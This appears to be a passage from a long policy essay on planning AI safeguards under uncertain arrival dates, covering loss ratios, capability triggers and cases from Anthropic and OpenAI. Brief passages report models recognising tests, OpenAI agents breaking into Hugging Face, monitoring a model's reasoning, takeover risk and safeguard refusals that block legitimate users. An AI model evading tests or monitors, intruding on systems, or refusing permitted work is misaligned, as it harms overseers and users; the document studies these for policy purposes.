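Some decisions require only a rough idea of leverage. In the post's example, a person can start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If they assume that AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options tie, because five years at 1.4 equal seven years at 1. Weighting by Greenblatt's shares puts the degree slightly ahead, by 63 to 60, since the person misses the first 15 but gains 40% on the next 45. If leverage is three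 times as high before 2029, the degree still scores 63 but starting at once scores 90. Starting at once is better if early leverage exceeds 1.2, so the person doesn't need to know whether it is 2 or 3. Legislators who can pass a rough law now or a 40% better one in two years face a similar choice.

The weighted shares are not a forecast. A planner who fed them into the planning-date formula would be counting caution twice.

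### The case for the early tail

An arrival within a year or two would leave society the least time to prepare and to correct its mistakes. Few people would have worked on the problem by then, so each of them would matter more. Planners can also predict the conditions of an early arrival better, because they know which companies lead, what methods those companies use and who governs the countries they work in. A plan for 2040 may be addressed to companies that will no longer exist by then.

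Delaney's *What timelines to act on* adds that if the overall risk is low, much of it probably comes from unusually early arrivals. For example, if a catastrophe has a 30% chance when AI arrives in the earliest fifth of the forecast and a 5% chance otherwise, the total risk is 10%, with 6 points from the earliest fifth and 4 from the rest. Someone who wants to prevent catastrophe should then worry most about early arrival, even though it is unlikely.

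The argument reverses for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely. If the chance of catastrophe is 95% after an early arrival and 80% after a later one, then 94% of the good outcomes follow later arrivals, so later arrivals may be the ones worth improving. Delaney calls this approach "playing to your outs".

Both arguments assume that effort makes the most difference when success is neither nearly certain nor nearly hopeless. On the S-shaped curve usually used to model this, an effort that raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% would raise a 90% chance only to 93%, and a 5% chance only to about 7%. If society has a 50% chance of coping with an early arrival and a 90% chance of coping with a late one, effort on the early case raises the chance of success about three times as much, as in the Multiplier example. If the chances are 5% and 50%, effort on the late case raises it about four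 times as much. Much of the dispute over early and late planning is therefore about how society would fare in each case, which can't be determined by forecasting the arrival date.

Delaney finds the reasons for early planning a bit stronger and tentatively suggests focusing on about the 30th percentile of the forecast, which is month 16 in the running example.

### The case for the late tail

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question whether planning for a very early arrival does more good. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Their main concern is a takeover by AI systems. They argue that preventing a takeover is worth more the better the future that follows, so a planner should multiply the reduction in risk by the value of that future.

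To estimate this value, each of them multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all resources, that no other catastrophe derails civilisation, that enough people with power have good values, and that society then avoids serious failures of reflection and bargaining. On their scale, a future after an AI takeover has a value of 0 and the best achievable future has a value of 1.

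| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both rank 2035 highest. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change the order.) An early arrival raises the risk that a few people seize power, and a late one gives authoritarian governments, particularly China's, more influence over the result. On these figures, work aimed at 2027 is worth as much as the same effort aimed at 2035 only if it reduces takeover risk by 29% more, by Taylor's estimate, or 54% more, by MacAskill's.

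MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet that condition. They doubt that funders do, because turning money into trained staff and working organisations takes time, and they advise funders to focus on dates nearer 2035. For work on making the future better, rather than preventing a takeover, they tentatively favour dates such as 2045, when they think society is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

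Resources may also grow in the meantime. By one estimate, the effective altruism community, which has supported much AI safety work, has grown 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, resources would multiply by between two and six over eight years, which could outweigh a threefold advantage for early effort. But governments and other funders would probably be spending more by then, leaving fewer neglected problems. A movement can also lose its money or its purpose.

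MacAskill and Taylor don't put much trust in their numbers, and write that they could easily have ranked the early date highest with a slightly different model or on a different day. The estimates also concern the distant future, which matters little to an official trying to prevent fraud or the theft of a model. But the argument about resources applies to that official too, since a regulator with eight more years of hiring and training will be able to do things that today's regulator can't.

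### Broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord bases his case for planning for a late arrival on the width of the forecasts. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred. Ord points out that Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for expecting AI soon, has a forecast with a similar shape. Its most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

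Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for arrival in the next term, the most likely one, would be unprepared about two times in three.

Ord warns governments against two responses to this uncertainty. The first is to treat disagreement among experts as permission to assume whichever date is convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting within a year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait until the uncertainty clears, which Ord thinks will probably happen only when the events are already under way.

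Ord's main argument for planning for a late arrival is that slow projects keep more of their value than people suppose. He thinks there is about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book or a new organisation that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. Such a project is worth choosing over a quick one that works in every case if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good when it finishes in time. If effort has three times the leverage when AI arrives within those five years, the figure rises to 1.75. For someone who shares Kokotajlo's median of four years, a four-year project would need to be twice as good, or four times as good with triple leverage. Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, and guesses that a best option taking five to ten years to pay off would remain the best about half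 the time.

The world would also be different by the time of a late arrival. By 2035 the leading companies may have changed, perhaps after a financial bubble bursts, and China may have built its own advanced chip industry. Unemployment caused by AI might have made strict regulation popular. Nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had a large language model. He concludes that planners who take late dates seriously should be less attached to measures designed around today's companies and politicians, and more open to measures that would fail today. Even a well-drafted law is a poor choice for a late arrival if it names today's technical methods.

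### When the date passes and nothing happens

Warnings can lose credibility when their predicted dates pass uneventfully. Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* took its name from his earlier median forecast, but by the time he and his co-authors wrote it, 2027 had become more of an illustrative early case. Many news outlets still reported it as a precise prediction. Ord expects some people to treat the whole concern about AI as discredited if 2027 is uneventful. He also expects that people who warned of transformative effects would lose much of their influence if a decade passed without them.

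An example with invented numbers shows how much a false warning could reduce the chance of later action. Suppose ministers have an 80% chance of acting on a warning, but a 40% chance if an earlier one has proved false. If a campaigner announces the 10th percentile of a forecast as the date of the danger, the warning will prove false nine times out of ten. The average chance that ministers act on a new warning when the danger does come is then 44%. If the campaigner says instead that there is a 10% chance of the danger arriving by that date, an uneventful year will not prove the statement false, but ministers may find it easier to ignore.

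Nobody seems to have measured how much trust forecasters lose when an AI development doesn't arrive by the date they predicted. Sceptics risk losing trust too if they assure a government that nothing will happen before 2040 and are wrong, and the government may be unprotected when it finds out.

A false alarm damages credibility more through the prediction than through the measure. A developer can install a filter at the 10th percentile and explain that it probably isn't needed yet. Officials have a harder time defending costly public restrictions this way, because they usually have to persuade people that the danger is close. For such restrictions, the credibility lost through a false alarm should be counted in the cost of being early, which lowers R.

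### Whether early work carries over

People who favour planning for the early tail reply that their work will still be useful if AI arrives late, while work that needs a decade is mostly wasted if AI arrives soon. Delaney makes a similar argument about option value, that people who prepare for an early arrival have time to change course if progress is slow, but those who prepare for a late one do not if progress is fast.

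This is plausible for tests, trained inspectors and better security, which keep most of their value whenever the crossing comes. MacAskill and Taylor also accept that research aimed at early dates builds a community that could later turn to other problems. But they and Delaney note that some work for a late arrival has to begin now. Nobody can fit ten years of building a research field or negotiating between states into the final two, so a planner who always puts the near term first may never start that work.

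Work done to prepare for an early arrival can also do harm if AI arrives late. A hastily written rule may become entrenched, and officials may use up trust and political favours they will need later. Ord advises people who take late dates seriously to compromise their values less to please whoever currently runs the leading companies and governments. The argument that work aimed at an early arrival will still be useful if AI arrives late is therefore good for preparation but much weaker for restrictions.

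Some slow work is also useful if advanced AI arrives early. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that an unfinished research programme can still guide capable AI systems when they take over part of the research. His argument doesn't extend to a half-negotiated treaty, and it holds for research only if people can trust those systems with the work, and much of the research is meant to establish whether they can.

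### Hedging, betting and regret

*Hedging* against an early arrival means putting more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, while still preparing for other dates. *Betting* on it means acting as if it will happen, and Ord suspects that some AI safety professionals already do this.

How far a planner should spread the effort depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the hundredth million dollars did as much good as the first, the best plan would be to spend everything on the period with the highest weighted share. In practice, returns diminish because each period has a limited number of good projects. If doubling the money for a period always adds the same amount of good before weighting, the best budget matches the weighted shares, with 44% for the years before 2029 in the Multiplier example. If returns diminish more slowly, so that it takes four times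 the money to do twice the good, the best share for those years is 63%. A budget with a large early share can therefore still be a hedge. These calculations assume that each project helps in only one period, but a project that helps in several should be credited for all of them.

People may also lean towards planning for an early arrival to avoid regret. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early. A quick project does 8 units of good if AI arrives early and 4 if it arrives late, while a slow project does none if it arrives early and 10 if it arrives late.

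| | AI arrives early (20%) | AI arrives late (80%) | Average good done | Largest possible regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick project | 8 | 4 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Slow project | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 8 |

*Regret* here means how much less a project achieved than the better choice would have. Someone who wants to minimize the worst possible regret picks the quick project, although the slow one does much more good on average. Ord admits that he would regret starting a five-year book project if transformative AI arrived before he finished, but he doesn't think a one-in-five chance of this is a good reason not to write the book.

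Minimising *average* regret always gives the same answer as maximising average good, so the two approaches differ only when a planner minimises the largest regret instead. Here the average regret is 4.8 for the quick project and 1.6 for the slow one. Focusing on the largest regret may be reasonable for someone who agrees with Collingridge that nobody can put meaningful odds on the future of a young technology, since it can be calculated without odds. It is less reasonable for someone who already has a forecast and is willing to act on it.

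### Whether forecasts err in one direction

If forecasters reliably expected AI too late or too early, a planner might correct the forecast instead. The best evidence of such an error comes from benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups performed about equally well overall.

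Both groups underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that models went on to achieve:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

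The superforecasters' predictions imply about a 1 in 740 chance of all three results happening together, but only if the results were unrelated. They were closely related, because rapid improvement in language models would raise every score at once, so the table is better evidence of one large mistake than of three.

Forecasts may be too low again. The institute's more recent expert panel gave low median forecasts for a difficult coding benchmark, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* argues that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But a quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected the best model to solve at least 60% of the benchmark's problems by 2030.

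Other forecasts have missed in both directions. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on public attention to AI.

Forecasts of arrival dates have moved both ways too. Ord reports that over five years the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5. Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI", a less demanding standard, then moved later between 2025 and July 2026, when it was August 2028. Since 2023 Kokotajlo has moved his dates later, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects a slower transition, has moved his earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, still expected a long wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*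 (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050 for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work, and the median superforecaster gave 2047, both assuming that such AI arrives before 2100.

Even forecasters who reason perfectly will often move their predicted date later as time passes, so a later date does not prove that the earlier forecast was too hasty. In the running example, if a year passes without a crossing and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves from month 24 to about month 29 because the earliest outcomes are no longer possible.

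The benchmark evidence also doesn't transfer directly to arrival dates, because models can exceed expectations on tests and still be slow to change the world. It is most relevant to thresholds that developers define by test performance, and it gives planners some reason to move their forecasts for those thresholds earlier. It gives less support for moving a forecast in either direction when the danger depends on how widely people use a model.

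The size of the correction may not matter much for some measures. The leader of PauseAI US, a campaign to halt the development of the most advanced models, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a plan is probably fragile if it changes with every small update. If the forecast in the running example is a quarter too slow, the planning date for a measure with an R of 9 moves from month 9 to about month 7. The date for a measure with an R of 1/4 moves from month 46 to about month 34. Precise forecasts are therefore more useful for planning burdensome restrictions than for planning light precautions. An indefinite pause is burdensome, so its supporters need to show that its benefits outweigh its burdens for a wide range of arrival dates.

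### A portfolio with several dates

The next table describes a small portfolio for a threshold with the running example's forecast. The loss ratios and lead times are invented.

| Measure | R | Percentile to follow | In force by | Lead time | Start work | Extra loss if in force at month 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government staff who can test models | 19 | 5th | month 6.8 | 12 months | now, already late | 82% |
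| Filter on requests for help with biological weapons | 9 | 10th | month 9 | 6 months | month 3 | 27% |
| Licences for companies that train the most capable models | 1 | 50th | month 24 | 24 months | now | 9% |
| Limits on ordinary businesses' use of those models | 1/4 | 80th | month 46 | 24 months | month 22 | 68% |

The last column shows what happens if the planner uses Delaney's 30th percentile, month 16, for every measure. This is close to the best date for licences, but the government would get people who can test models about nine months too late, and ordinary businesses would be burdened two and a half years too early. Any other single date would also be wrong for some measures. Month 9 would suit the filter, for example, but would start the limits on businesses even earlier.

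The measures differ because they impose different burdens and protect against different things. Training staff too early wastes little. Limits on businesses deprive many people of a useful tool and protect them only a little, since the danger in this example comes mainly from a few misusers. Because there is a 20% chance that AI never crosses the threshold, those limits should have no set date.

The measures also do not take effect in the order in which work on them starts. Drafting the licensing law has to begin today, before work on the filter, although the filter should be in force 15 months sooner. A planner who started with the measure due first would finish the filter on time but the law late.

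Organisations can divide this work. Delaney suggests that people inside AI companies and in key government posts should focus on a very early arrival, while students should prepare for a later one, even if they all hold the same forecast. Policy work within companies can have an effect quickly, whereas work on Chinese domestic policy or with smaller powers tends to matter more if the arrival is later. The division fails if each group assumes that another is covering the dates it has left out, and Delaney says it would be useful to know how much effort currently goes to each range of dates.

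## Acting on warning signs instead of forecast dates

Every date in that portfolio depends on a forecast that may be wrong by years. A developer doesn't need the forecast if it ties a safeguard to a trigger instead of a date. For example, it can promise to switch on a filter when tests show that a model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, rather than in month 9. Judging what a model can do today is easier than predicting when a future model will be able to do it.

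Deciding whether a model has crossed a warning threshold is still a judgement, and it can be wrong. Tests can put a safe model over the threshold (a *false alarm*), so that the safeguard arrives too early, or put a dangerous model under it (a *miss*), so that the safeguard arrives too late. The damage from either error depends on how long it lasts. While models keep improving, a false alarm is an error only until a later model does cross the threshold. A miss lasts until somebody notices it. Frequent testing can shorten a miss, but that doesn't help if the harm is permanent, as when a dangerous model's weights have been published.

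### Where to set the bar

Suppose a threshold lies at 100 points on an ability scale, and tests measure a model's ability with an error whose standard deviation is 10 points. The developer has to choose the score at which to act.

| Act if the model scores at least | Chance of missing a model whose true ability is 110 | Chance of a false alarm for a model whose true ability is 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
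| 110 | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 16% | 16% |
| 90 | 2% | 50% |
| 80 | 0.1% | 84% |

Setting the bar below the threshold creates a *safety margin*, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. Moving the bar cannot reduce both, but a more precise test can. If the standard deviation fell to 5 points, a bar at 100 would cut both error rates in the table to 2%.

The right margin depends on the loss ratio, R. Suppose the developer considered all abilities near the threshold of 100 about equally likely before the test. A score of 87 then means about a 10% chance that the model's true ability is above 100, so a developer with an R of 9 should act on any score of 87 or more, a margin of 13 points. With an R of 19 the margin is 16 points, and with an R of 1 there is none. If abilities rise by 2 points a month, a 13-point margin triggers the safeguard about six months earlier than no margin would. Halving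 the test's error halves the margin, which avoids about three months of probably needless protection.

The margin also has to allow for capability gains after the test. If the developer tests only every three months, a model could gain 6 points before the next check. Users may also make a released model more capable by connecting it to better tools.

Another way to reduce misses is to change the standard of proof. If a company acts only when it is 95% confident that a model is over the threshold, then in the example it acts on scores above 116. If it acts unless it is 95% confident that the model is under the threshold, it acts on scores above 84. These cutoffs are about 33 points apart on the same test, or 16 months of progress. Requiring 95% confidence in the danger amounts to setting R at 1/19, which treats a month of needless protection as 19 times worse than a month without necessary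 protection. Many people who ask for proof before acting probably don't think needless protection is that much worse.

AI companies usually express the more cautious rule as "we cannot rule it out". Taken literally, this would require every safeguard for every model, since nobody can rule out a danger completely. In practice, the company decides how small a chance it will ignore, and that decision implies a loss ratio even if nobody writes one down. The rule gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because an inconclusive test obliges them to act early, whereas a rule requiring proof of danger would let them continue without the safeguard.

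### When the warning is too short or the test is wrong

A trigger works only if it leaves enough time to put the safeguard in place. If a filter takes six months to build and AI test scores rise by 2 points a month, work has to start 12 points before the developer needs the filter. The developer can therefore set a lower trigger for starting work and a higher one for switching the filter on. This doesn't help much with measures that take years. A fortified building that takes 24 months to complete would need a trigger 48 points early, when test scores may be a poor guide to the danger. Someone has to decide to start such projects based on a forecast.

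Warning signs can leave very little time to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two main levels, High and Critical. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated another, Astra, as Critical on 1 September, less than seven months later. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that its concern about Astra came from tests run over the previous few days. Any protection that would take months to build had to exist already, or OpenAI had to hold back work on Astra until the protection was ready.

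OpenAI did hold back some of the work. A pause like this makes a trigger usable even when the safeguard takes longer to prepare than the warning allows, because the developer stops until the safeguard is ready. Pausing delays the work, and it doesn't protect against a model that someone else has already released.

Tests can also stop working if models recognise them or find them too easy. Recognition can make a test worse than useless, as the earlier example of a test's value showed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. A perfect score also doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure, so it is little use for setting the next trigger.

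Sometimes the threshold is in the wrong place. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes none of the attack to Astra and says the safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented it. If that is right, OpenAI had the necessary safeguards but had not applied them to its own testing. A wider margin on a capability test would not have fixed this, because the missing safeguards were for models used inside the company.

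### Acting before proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to capability thresholds. In 2025 it required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that had reached certain thresholds or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, but it began preparing because it expected that a later model might. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections on, although it had not determined whether the model needed them.

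The main measure was a set of classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They target long, step-by-step assistance, not single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems holding the model's weights. It expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions, but its staff could practise running the system before they were sure they needed it. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it was still running contests to break its biological-weapons classifiers in September 2026, so the classifiers have lasted more than 15 months.

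OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, which means it could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm, but acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that it could. Fortune (2025) reported that the model would refuse requests that might be meant to help someone make a bioweapon, and that experts would review suspicious ones. The refusals probably also affected some students and biologists with innocent questions. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers.

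AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the system performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as earlier models such as o3. OpenAI had released o3 without treating it as High, so the company's caution may have changed in July more than the models' abilities did. Alternatively, the same knowledge may be more dangerous in a system that can act for its user, which question-and-answer tests would not show. Within weeks, OpenAI extended the precaution to GPT-5, again without definitive evidence, and has kept it for later models in that family. OpenAI has not publicly established whether ChatGPT agent needed it.

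In cybersecurity, OpenAI had more warning. In November 2025 it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, fell short of High, but expected abilities to keep rising quickly. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can either develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws unknown to their makers, or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach that level, which applied a safety margin to its planning instead of to a test score.

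OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. OpenAI added automated monitoring and reserved the most advanced security uses for vetted customers. Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* reports that paying ChatGPT users could still use the model for ordinary programming, but that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model on a large scale. In March, OpenAI extended the High safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

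The February safeguards were at most about seven months early, and they may have been on time. By 1 September, OpenAI had positive evidence that Astra had passed Critical, the level above High. If GPT-5.3-Codex was below High, some later model must have crossed High in those seven months.

In Astra's case, the company's suspicion turned out, by its own account, to be right. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical, meaning able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning for signs of risky action. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the early evidence on Astra and the Hugging Face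 attack as reasons for stronger controls throughout training.

In further tests on the new version of ExploitBench, Astra found two unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests, it took control of a computer through a hardened web browser and gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. Because OpenAI had already acted on "cannot rule out", the stricter controls took effect 25 days earlier than if it had waited for that conclusion.

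The caution restricts customers' access and interrupts their work. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface stops. OpenAI said it expected more friction than it ultimately wanted. It also reported that, in tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for the other safeguards to catch.

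### Whether the 2025 biology safeguards came too early

The best evidence on the biology decisions comes from a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

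Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells, 69% against 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI hinders people, to 2.62.

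The trial was too small to settle whether the safeguards of May and July 2025 were premature, although on its face the result suggests they were. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

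The estimate for a typical task can still inform a decision. Treating it as a lognormal distribution gives about a 14% chance that the models more than doubled novices' chances of success. If doubling counts as real help, a developer with an R above about 6 should have kept the safeguards on even after seeing the results. The classifiers cost little and covered a narrow subject, so an R above 6 is plausible, unless criminals could easily have used another company's unprotected model.

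That calculation depends on the experiment being a fair measure of the danger, and in some ways it was not. An attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project, none of which the participants had to do. But an attacker might also have more than eight weeks, more skill at getting answers from AI, or special software built around the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is also more relevant to Anthropic's decision than to OpenAI's, because participants had Claude Opus 4 from the start but only ordinary chat models from OpenAI, with GPT-5 added on day 28 of the 39 working days.

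Computer-based tests had suggested otherwise. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tests as novices with only the internet. Answering questions about laboratory work is evidently a poor guide to whether someone can do the work, so a trigger based on question scores will tend to go off too early when the concern is novices working by hand.

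How early the safeguards were depends on why the AI users failed. If they lacked manual skill, better chatbots might not help them much for years. But a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If that was the reason, safeguards that were unnecessary in 2025 may have become necessary soon afterwards, because newer models tend to correct such errors. No published trial has repeated the experiment with 2026 models.

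The companies also could not have waited for the trial's results. The trial began about a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and the results appeared nine months after the activation. Experts and superforecasters the researchers surveyed expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. With forecasts like those and no laboratory results, turning on a narrow filter was reasonable whether or not it was premature.

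### Making false alarms cheaper

A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out danger will have many false alarms, so it matters how much harm each one does. One way to limit the harm is to give a rule an *expiry date*, after which it ends unless someone renews it. This prevents an unnecessary rule from staying in place because officials do nothing, but a necessary rule may lapse for the same reason.

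Suppose, as an invented example, that after two years a rule has an even chance of being unnecessary. If legislators have to repeal it, they leave an unnecessary rule in place 80% of the time, because of other business or pressure from people it benefits. If it expires automatically, they renew an unnecessary rule only 10% of the time, but also let a necessary one lapse 10% of the time. Expiry then has the lower expected loss if R, the loss from lacking a necessary rule divided by the loss from keeping an unnecessary one, is below 7. If the chance that the rule is unnecessary is only 20%, R must be below 1.75. Expiry dates therefore suit burdensome rules against doubtful dangers, but are a poor choice for a filter that imposes little burden and protects against a weapon that could kill thousands.

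A *scheduled review* obliges officials to reconsider a rule on a set date but leaves it in force if they do nothing. This avoids accidental lapses but removes fewer unnecessary rules than automatic expiry does. Anthropic said it might remove its ASL-3 protections, but it promised neither an expiry date nor a date by which it would decide. The classifiers may have lasted because newer models need them, or because nothing required Anthropic to reconsider them.

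On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He has also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

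Amodei's proposed wait would also limit disruption by applying only to the strongest models, so most businesses and small developers would carry on as usual. The threshold would have to rise as models improve, or the rule would end up covering ordinary models, as Hanson fears. The rule also would not cover models just below the threshold, and open-weight models reach the abilities of leading closed ones within months. A short wait helps only if evaluators can find the important faults before it ends. A 14-day trial might help to establish whether they can.

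### When a commitment starts to bind

A false alarm also does less harm if the developer can drop the measure at will, but the developer can then drop it when the alarm is real too.

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pause was a fallback in case a warning sign came too late for safeguards to be ready. Keeping this commitment required almost no sacrifice while dangerous abilities were far off, but more as they came closer. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better, according to The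 Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes two justifications. The main one is Kaplan's point about rivals. The company also argues that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have raised it just as easily when it made the pledge in 2023.

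The other justification is that the trigger gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, since doing so would have obliged it to adopt very expensive measures or even to pause. On this account, stricter required responses lead to more missed warning signs, because the people who interpret the test also bear the consequences of the result. The cases above are consistent with this, since Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to act without proof when the measure was mostly a filter, monitoring or tighter security. However, these are only a few decisions by two companies, and OpenAI also delayed part of Astra's development on incomplete evidence.

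If the problem is that developers judge their own models, outsiders could judge them instead, and the pledge could stay. Version 3.0 goes part of the way. Anthropic now has to publish reports on the risks of its models, and experts without major conflicts of interest will review those reports. The reviewers can embarrass the company but cannot make it stop. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of dated goals. One was to develop an automated method for finding ways round its weapons filters by January 2027, which it finished in October 2026. Dated goals are useful for building safeguards, but they do not make a model's release depend on whether its safeguards are ready.

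Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes that some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work, and accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking the pledge. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. If he is right, the change also weakens later triggers, including those of other companies, because fewer people will believe them.

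Anthropic has since slowed down twice without the pledge, in August and November. Its share price rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, so investors did not seem to think the delay would hurt it badly. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and unconfirmed rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating at the same time. The two delays do not replace the pledge, because outsiders cannot know beforehand whether a company that is free to choose will pause.

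*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would bind the company's rivals as well, with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, and limits on how quickly AI systems can be used to build their successors. A law would weaken the argument that it is pointless for one company to stop alone, and it would be harder for a company to rewrite once the limits became burdensome. But a badly placed legal threshold would also be hard to correct, which makes it more harmful. An American law would not bind developers in China, so companies could still argue that stopping is pointless if those developers continue.
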